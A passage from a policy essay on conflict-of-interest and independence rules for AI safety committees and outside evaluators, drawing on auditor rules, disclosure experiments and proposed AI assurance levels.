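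Someone outside the committee should also check its work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses "assurance" to mean evidence-backed statements that an organisation's controls and governance are effective, and it lists safety committees and release decisions among the things an internal auditor could examine. An auditor could ask, for example, whether members saw the full test results before they voted, and whether the company carried out the safeguards the members demanded.

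A financial interest is a bigger problem for a committee member than for an evaluator because the member has the power to decide. An evaluator who wants a release can slant a report, which others may question, but a member with the deciding vote can allow the release. OpenAI's original committee only made recommendations, so the full board could have overruled a member who wanted to protect a shareholding. The present committee has no obvious body above it that could do so on safety.

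If a release needs the committee's approval, a member who wants to avoid a delay has to vote for the model and take responsibility. If the committee can only intervene to stop a release, the member can avoid a delay by doing nothing. OpenAI's committee has both kinds of power, although Kolter's testimony was about requests for delay, and the contract with the approval right is not public.

### Shares and options

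The best argument for letting members own shares is that a safety disaster could ruin the developer. A director whose savings are tied up in the company for ten years should care about lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers' trust. Someone on a flat fee gets paid whether or not the model causes harm. Shares also help recruit people with the technical knowledge the committee needs, and a ban on owning them might exclude many former employees.

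These are good reasons for an ordinary director to own shares, but they are less convincing for someone who can delay a product, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a member holds $2 million in shares, and delaying a model's release is expected to cut their price by 5%. Voting for the delay would cost her $100,000. Now suppose that releasing the model on time carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, and that the delay would remove that chance. Her expected loss from the release is $20,000, so she would be $80,000 better off, on average, voting to release. Judging by her own money alone, she would prefer a delay only if the chance of disaster were above 5%.

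Most people outside the company would want a delay even if the risk of a disaster were well below 5%. Her shares give her a financial reason to avoid a disaster, but only up to the $2 million she could lose, regardless of the harm to other people.

Stock options make the problem worse. Suppose she instead has the right to buy $2 million of shares for $1.6 million, which is worth $400,000 if she uses it today. A 5% fall in the share price would still cost her $100,000, but that is now a quarter of her stake. A disaster would cost her only $400,000, so if she considered only money, she would prefer a release unless the chance of disaster were above 25%.

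This example leaves a lot out. A short delay might barely affect the price, or might raise it if investors were worried about safety. A member who can't sell for years may not care about a temporary fall. Someone worth $50 million may not notice $100,000, and most people would not risk other people's lives for it. But outsiders can't tell which members would resist the temptation, and the sum could be much larger just before a public share sale. A reasonable outsider who knew about the $2 million would have grounds to doubt her vote.

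A member can't solve this by withdrawing from decisions that affect the share price, because those are the decisions the committee exists to make. It would be better to bar members from holding the developer's shares or options and to pay them a fixed fee that the developer publishes. The recruitment problem is easier to solve here than for outside evaluators. If a new member has shares she can't sell, the developer can buy them for a fixed sum before she starts. This resembles the exception in Rule 10A-3 for fixed pensions, which also lets people keep what they have earned from the company without giving them a stake in its future.

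A ban on personal shares wouldn't remove every financial pressure at OpenAI. The Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so a 5% fall in its value would cost the Foundation about $10 billion. The Foundation plans to spend some of its wealth on curing diseases, so a member with no shares could sincerely believe that protecting $10 billion of medical grants would serve the mission. The mission-only term doesn't clearly forbid that reasoning. The money would at least go to other people, but the attorneys general should make clear that the Foundation's endowment is not a reason to release a model.

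### Former employees

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He joined the committee about five years after leaving, so even a fairly long cooling-off period would not have excluded him. The announcements of his appointment don't mention shares, so outsiders can't tell whether a share ban would affect him.

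He also did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used across the industry that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. If the committee has to judge a safeguard based on this method, he will in a sense be reviewing his own work. Excluding him would be silly, since he presumably knows the method's weaknesses better than almost anyone. The work is also old and public, and many others have built on it. But a member who designed a particular safeguard at the company last year should let an outsider assess it before the committee votes.

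People who held senior jobs at the developer should probably wait two years before joining the committee. Rule 10A-3 has no such cooling-off period, and the SEC left the matter to the stock exchanges. A wait longer than the one-year period for auditors would do little harm here because a committee needs perhaps five members, not dozens of specialists. Members should also wait before taking a paid job at the developer, since someone who hopes to become its head of research has a reason not to annoy its managers.

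Christiano's other ties are harder to classify. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests frontier models, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This protects the government's work, but the center loses his help with evaluating models, one of the subjects he knows best. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and left in 2024. A past unpaid or fixed-fee role at a rival seems harmless, but shares in one would not be, because he could then profit from delaying OpenAI's model.

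He also founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began. METR is now one of the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. So a committee that reads METR's reports will include the founder of the organisation METR came from. None of the auditor independence rules deals well with this, because the tie is between two overseers rather than with the developer. It might make him trust METR's findings too readily, or help him see their limits. Disclosing the tie and getting a second evaluator's report should be enough.

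Christiano also has strong public views about the risks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of catastrophic loss of control of AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and says the industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Independence rules concern ties rather than opinions, so these views would not count against his independence, though OpenAI's investors might think they make him too ready to delay a model. People who make decisions are bound to have views about risk, but an evaluator with Christiano's views should still report a reassuring test result as accurately as a frightening one.

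### Outside research and related businesses

Kolter's university post would not breach Rule 10A-3. The rule counts a payment to an organisation as a payment to a committee member only if the member is a partner, an executive or something similar there, and the organisation provides accounting, legal, consulting, banking or financial advice to the company. If a developer gave a member's university $1 million for research, the grant would therefore probably not count. If the developer instead paid the member $1,000 directly to advise on the same project, the member would fail the rule's independence test.

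This is backwards for a safety committee. A grant that pays for four doctoral students may matter much more to a professor than $1,000, and the developer can decline to renew it. The fee ban should therefore cover any research money that a member controls. It need not cover a gift to another department, or free access to a model on the terms the developer offers all researchers. Universities may object that developers are among the few who can afford this research, but a professor who needs the money can let someone else serve on the committee.

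Rule 10A-3 bans fees from the company to the director, so being a customer doesn't breach it. OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, but neither is publicly known to be on the safety committee. D'Angelo, who is on the committee, runs Quora, whose Poe service sells access to models from OpenAI and its competitors.

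A customer's interests are also mixed. A business that depends on OpenAI's models might want a better one quickly, but it would suffer if the model were unsafe or broke the law. Quora could gain or lose from a model's delay, depending on whether its users wanted that model or were happy with a rival's. These facts don't show that any director is biased, but they are a reason to ask about the size and terms of the relationship. Buying a few hundred subscriptions at the public price shouldn't disqualify a company's chief executive from the committee. Getting early access to new models or a large private discount probably should, because OpenAI's managers could withdraw these benefits.

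A member has a clearer conflict if they own part of a business that sells to the developer, such as a firm that tests models for security flaws. It is debatable whether such testing counts as "consulting" under Rule 10A-3, so a rule for safety committees should name it. Either the developer should have to stop buying from the firm, or the member should leave the committee.

### Long service

D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, so he has served longer than an audit partner may lead a company's audit. He was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he kept his seat after Altman returned. His case suggests that directors do not necessarily become more obedient the longer they serve. Long service may also give a director the confidence and knowledge to challenge a founder, especially when the technical staff change often.

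Auditors rotate partly so that a successor will review old judgments afresh. A committee that decides on releases has less need to replace all its members for this reason if it also reads reports from outside evaluators. Part-time members may also become familiar with a company's staff more slowly than auditors or embedded evaluators do. But a member can become attached to a decision to trust a particular safeguard, and directors who work together for years may stop asking awkward questions.

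OpenAI's committee is part of the Foundation's board, and most of that board's members also sit on the company's board. If the same people can remove a committee member for causing delays, members may become reluctant to cause them long before they reach any limit on service. This problem is more serious, and it resembles an auditor's worry about losing next year's contract.

A single term of perhaps six years would help with both problems. A member couldn't earn a renewal by being agreeable and would leave before the relationship became too comfortable. The terms should end in different years so that the committee never loses all its experience at once. Other directors should be able to remove a member mid-term only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or failing to do the work, and should have to tell the attorneys general the reason. The memorandum already requires OpenAI to tell California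 in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but this requirement may not cover replacing the member most likely to use that authority.

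## Should the rules for AI overseers be as strict?

Anyone writing rules for AI overseers could simply copy Rule 2-01 at full strength. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. AI overseers face the same pressures as auditors.
2. Bright-line rules reduce those pressures.
3. Disclosure or a general standard would not do as well.
4. The cost in lost expertise is bearable.

A ban on owning shares might pass all four tests while a long cooling-off period fails one, so the answer can differ for different kinds of ties.

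### Do AI overseers face the same pressures?

Like an auditor with a client, an evaluator can own a developer's shares, hope for a job there, sell it other services and grow fond of its staff. But some of the best-known evaluators, such as METR, refuse developers' money. People who choose to test AI models for danger are presumably already worried about AI, so one could argue that they are more likely to exaggerate a risk than to hide it.

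Good motives may protect against bias less than they seem to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments were consistent with their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said. An evaluator who works alongside a developer's engineers for months could come to share their confidence in a safeguard without wanting anything from the company. She could also absorb the fears of colleagues or donors who expect AI to go badly, and no rule about owning shares or taking jobs would prevent that.

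The premise holds well for shares and job offers, but it is less accurate for evaluators like METR, which depend on developers for access rather than fees.

### Do bright-line rules reduce the pressures?

A sceptic could point out that in more than twenty years, researchers have found little evidence that the independence rules make accounts more accurate. Partner rotation changed little on average in the United States, the link between non-audit fees and bad accounts is tiny, and auditors' one-year wait before joining a client has no clear benefit.

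However, a rule can remove a motive without visibly changing the average audit. Someone who owns no shares in a developer can't profit from a rise in its share price. Like rotation, the other rules may have more effect on AI evaluators than on auditors, because evaluators have less to fear from inspectors and courts.

The Gujarat experiment is the most convincing evidence that better incentives make overseers more accurate. But the experiment changed who paid the auditors and who checked their work, and Rule 2-01 changes neither. So the premise is plausible but unproven, and a regulator should be more willing to rely on it for a cheap rule than for an expensive one.

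### Would disclosure do as well?

Disclosure is the least disruptive alternative to a ban, because it keeps experts available and lets readers decide how far to trust them. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, found that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure.

The best-known evidence against it is from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which students acting as estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, they received written advice from another student, who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses by the estimators and others for high ones. Only some of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict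 of interest saw a notice about it.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results for the 147 students. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average result | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
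| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased, raising it by $4. Estimators seem to have become more sceptical, but not by enough, since the gap between the advice and their guesses widened by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have felt free to exaggerate more once the other person had received a warning (moral licensing), or may have inflated their advice to offset the discount they expected (strategic exaggeration).

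The advisers' tendency to undervalue the jars complicates the experiment, because it meant inflated advice was often closer to the truth. With disclosure, the estimators' average guess was almost exactly right, but they did worse because their individual guesses were further off. The fall in their earnings also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A second study avoided most of these problems. Its 261 participants advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, with more useful information and the same partner throughout. Advisers with a conflict exaggerated by an average of $31,351 when it was hidden and $51,562 when they had to disclose it. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. A later replication again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little effect on the estimators' guesses. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*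 (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined moral licensing and strategic exaggeration further and concluded that both can make advice worse.

Other experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect, and Church and Kuang found the same when the person receiving the advice could punish bad advice (both described in Cain and Banker, 2020, *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*). Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that the effect of disclosure depended on whether people saw the setting as one of "clients first" or "self-interests first".

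Cain and Banker reply that these experiments mostly caught obvious liars. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside that range had to be a lie. Cain helped run the original studies, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his distinction matters for AI. An evaluator who invents a test score risks exposure, while one who stops looking for dangerous abilities a day early can always say she looked hard enough, and may believe it. Disclosure backed by penalties might deter evaluators from inventing scores, but it would probably do little to keep them from ending the search early.

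Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which advisers earned a reward if people chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers kept quiet about the reward, 52% of people chose the worse lottery. When advisers disclosed it, 81% did. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they felt uncomfortable about costing the adviser money. In a further experiment, 84% chose the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict, and 52% did when a third party disclosed it. Readers of a published audit report would feel little of this pressure because they never meet the evaluator, but a safety committee that hears her present her findings might feel some.

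A disclosure may even make an evaluator more credible. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't, because the admission made him seem more expert. A note that an evaluator holds shares from her years on the developer's safety team could impress readers in the same way.

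Competition is unlikely to solve the problem. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But in a safety audit the client is usually the developer, so evaluators would be competing to please the company they evaluate.

Cain thinks disclosure is most likely to help experienced people who know how much to discount advice, such as institutional investors. A state agency that reads dozens of audits might learn to do this, but it would have to discount verdicts rather than numbers. An estimator who distrusts a suggestion of $24 can guess $18. If an evaluator who owns $2 million of a developer's shares reports that the developer's safeguards are adequate, the agency has no comparable way to adjust that finding.

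Evaluators have disclosed very little about how they were chosen and paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on this disclosure. The average was 0.15 out of 2, and all seven reports by organisations outside the developers scored zero. Low scores don't mean the evaluators had conflicts of interest, and newer reports may be better because AEF-1 requires disclosure.

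Most of the people in these experiments had little at stake, so we can't infer from the results whether disclosure would make professional evaluators more biased. The results are still a good reason not to rely on disclosure when an evaluator could remove the tie instead.

### Would a general standard do as well?

A general standard is a stronger alternative because it can exclude people, but someone has to apply it. If people believe their own biased judgments, as Moore and colleagues found, an evaluator is badly placed to decide whether her shares would affect her work. Even the SEC has rarely brought cases that rested mainly on its general standard, and AI evaluators have no equivalent regulator.

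A general standard therefore makes more sense as a backup to a few bright-line rules, as in Rule 2-01. For ties that are hard to define, such as a small stake in a rival developer, a general standard may be the only sensible rule.

### What would the rules cost in lost expertise?

Suppose an evaluator has 40 technical staff. Six left jobs at a developer within the past year, and eight hold shares in a developer. Four people are in both groups, so 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 have at least one of these ties.

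An industry-wide ban would stop all ten from evaluating any developer, leaving 30 people. But suppose five of the ten have ties only to developer A and the other five only to other developers. A client-specific ban would then remove just five people from an audit of A, leaving 35. The actual loss might be between five and ten people, because a large stake in A's rival is also a reason to exclude someone. If two of the other five had such stakes, 33 people could work on the audit.

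Losing five people out of 40 could leave an evaluator with too few specialists in one field. If only three of the 40 understand biological weapons and two of those have ties to A, one person would have to do the biological work with nobody to review it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI, so borrowing a replacement may be hard. The example also leaves out people who never join. An engineer with shares she can't sell may stay at the developer if an evaluator can't use her on the work she knows best.

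Some of the loss would be temporary. If all eight shareholders could sell at once, a one-year cooling-off period would exclude the six recent leavers, but they would all be eligible within a year. If nobody could sell, eight of the original ten would still be excluded after that year. In this example, persuading developers to buy back unsellable shares would therefore help more than shortening the cooling-off period.

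The burden therefore seems bearable if the bans are client-specific and apply to people who make the decisive judgments. It is even smaller for safety committees, which have few members. An industry-wide ban would be much harder to justify.

### The case for stricter rules

The auditors' rules might instead be too lenient for AI. Investors who lose money on false accounts can sometimes recover part of it in court, and the company can correct the accounts. If a developer releases a downloadable model that can help someone design a weapon, nobody can recall every copy. Outsiders also have fewer ways to discover a mistake in a safety evaluation. A company that invents profits may eventually run out of cash, and its lenders have good reason to look for warning signs, but a careless safety evaluation may look correct until someone misuses the model.

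The argument that irreversible harm justifies strict rules is weaker than it sounds, because an overlooked danger can cause the same harm as a hidden one. Suppose a team with no former employees would find 80% of dangerous flaws and report them all. A team that included former employees would find 90%, but their ties would lead it to suppress one in ten of its findings. It would report 81%, slightly more than the independent team. If it suppressed two in ten, it would report only 72%, less than the independent team.

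These numbers are invented, but making each missed flaw a thousand times more harmful would not change which team was better. Greater harm does justify spending more to avoid having to choose between the teams, for instance by buying out a former employee's shares or hiring a second expert to check her work.

A better argument for strictness is that overseers' work is hard to check. Nobody outside the conflicted team could tell whether it was suppressing one finding in ten or three in ten. A regulator that can't measure bias has good reason to remove its likely causes, including some that the law tolerates in auditors, most obviously payment by the client.

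### Matching strictness to the kind of audit

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, based on how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, and they generally ask for more independence at higher levels.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the audit could support | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | No glaring problems in one system, relying heavily on what the company says | Standard disclosure of conflicts and lighter rules |
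| 2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | The company followed its policies in the areas examined | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of income and disclosed terms |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The company is not hiding major training runs or safety gaps | Stricter financial disclosure and payment from a source other than the audited company |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Even a well-funded deception would come to light | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

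They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

The payment rule at level 3 is stricter than anything in Rule 2-01, which lets the client pay the auditor. The stricter rule makes sense because a level 3 audit is supposed to detect most deliberate concealment, and anyone who suspects a developer of deceiving its auditor will also suspect it of pressuring the auditor. But Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular source of money, and call for urgent research.

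They also suggest that AI evaluators may need a higher cap on income from one client than the usual 10% or 15%. Under their scheme, the level 2 rule on dependence on one client could be looser for AI evaluators than for auditors, while the level 3 rule on payment could be stricter.

The scheme's weakness is that a level 1 audit may be the only outside check before a dangerous model is released. The evaluator also has the least evidence at this level and has to trust the developer most. An evaluator with a conflict of interest could do more harm there than in a three-year audit with many colleagues. Strictness should therefore also depend on how people will use the result. A ban on owning shares for whoever judges the decisive test is easy enough to apply at every level, and Brundage and colleagues already propose one for lead auditors generally.

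The independence rules in Illinois's Act arguably don't match the task they apply to. Checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework is roughly a level 2 task, but the rules are closer to level 1.

### Missing standards and false reassurance

Even an independent auditor needs standards to audit against. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed the Illinois bill, told legislators in May that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. It warned that the audits would become "theater" and suggested that the state first commission a study of whether qualified auditors existed or could realistically exist.

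NetChoice is right that there is no agreed score that a model must reach to count as safe, but an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer followed its own published framework. If the developer promised to test for hacking ability before each release, the auditor can check whether it did. That is much harder if the developer promised only to keep risks "acceptable". A feasibility study would help identify such cases, but making every audit wait for it could delay the growth of the audit market that the study was meant to measure, because few firms will train auditors for work that no law requires.

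The objection is weaker against independence rules. Legislators can ban a virologist who tests a model from owning the developer's shares before anyone agrees on the best test for dangerous biological knowledge. Independence matters even more without agreed standards, because the result depends more on her judgment.

More worryingly, strict independence rules could lead people to trust bad audits. Suppose an evaluator with no ties to a developer tests a model for three weeks and finds no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues give a similar conclusion as an example for level 1, and warn that an audit at that level can't detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out. If the developer then announces that independent experts found the model safe, it exaggerates the result, and the evaluator's independence makes the exaggeration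 more convincing. Staufer and colleagues warn that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead people if the report on it is selective.

Independence rules also don't make an evaluator thorough. Scholl expects licensed auditors that compete for developers' business to apply the minimum safety rules and compete on speed and cost. An evaluator could do that without breaking any rule on shares, jobs or other services. Even when a report is good, the developer may not act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

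The independence rules should stay strict even when the tests are weak, because a weak test is worse if the evaluator has a conflict of interest. But the public needs to know the test's limits, so the published summary should state how long the evaluator had, what access it received and which dangers its tests could not have found, as well as the evaluator's ties to the developer. A developer that cites the audit in an announcement should have to include those limits.
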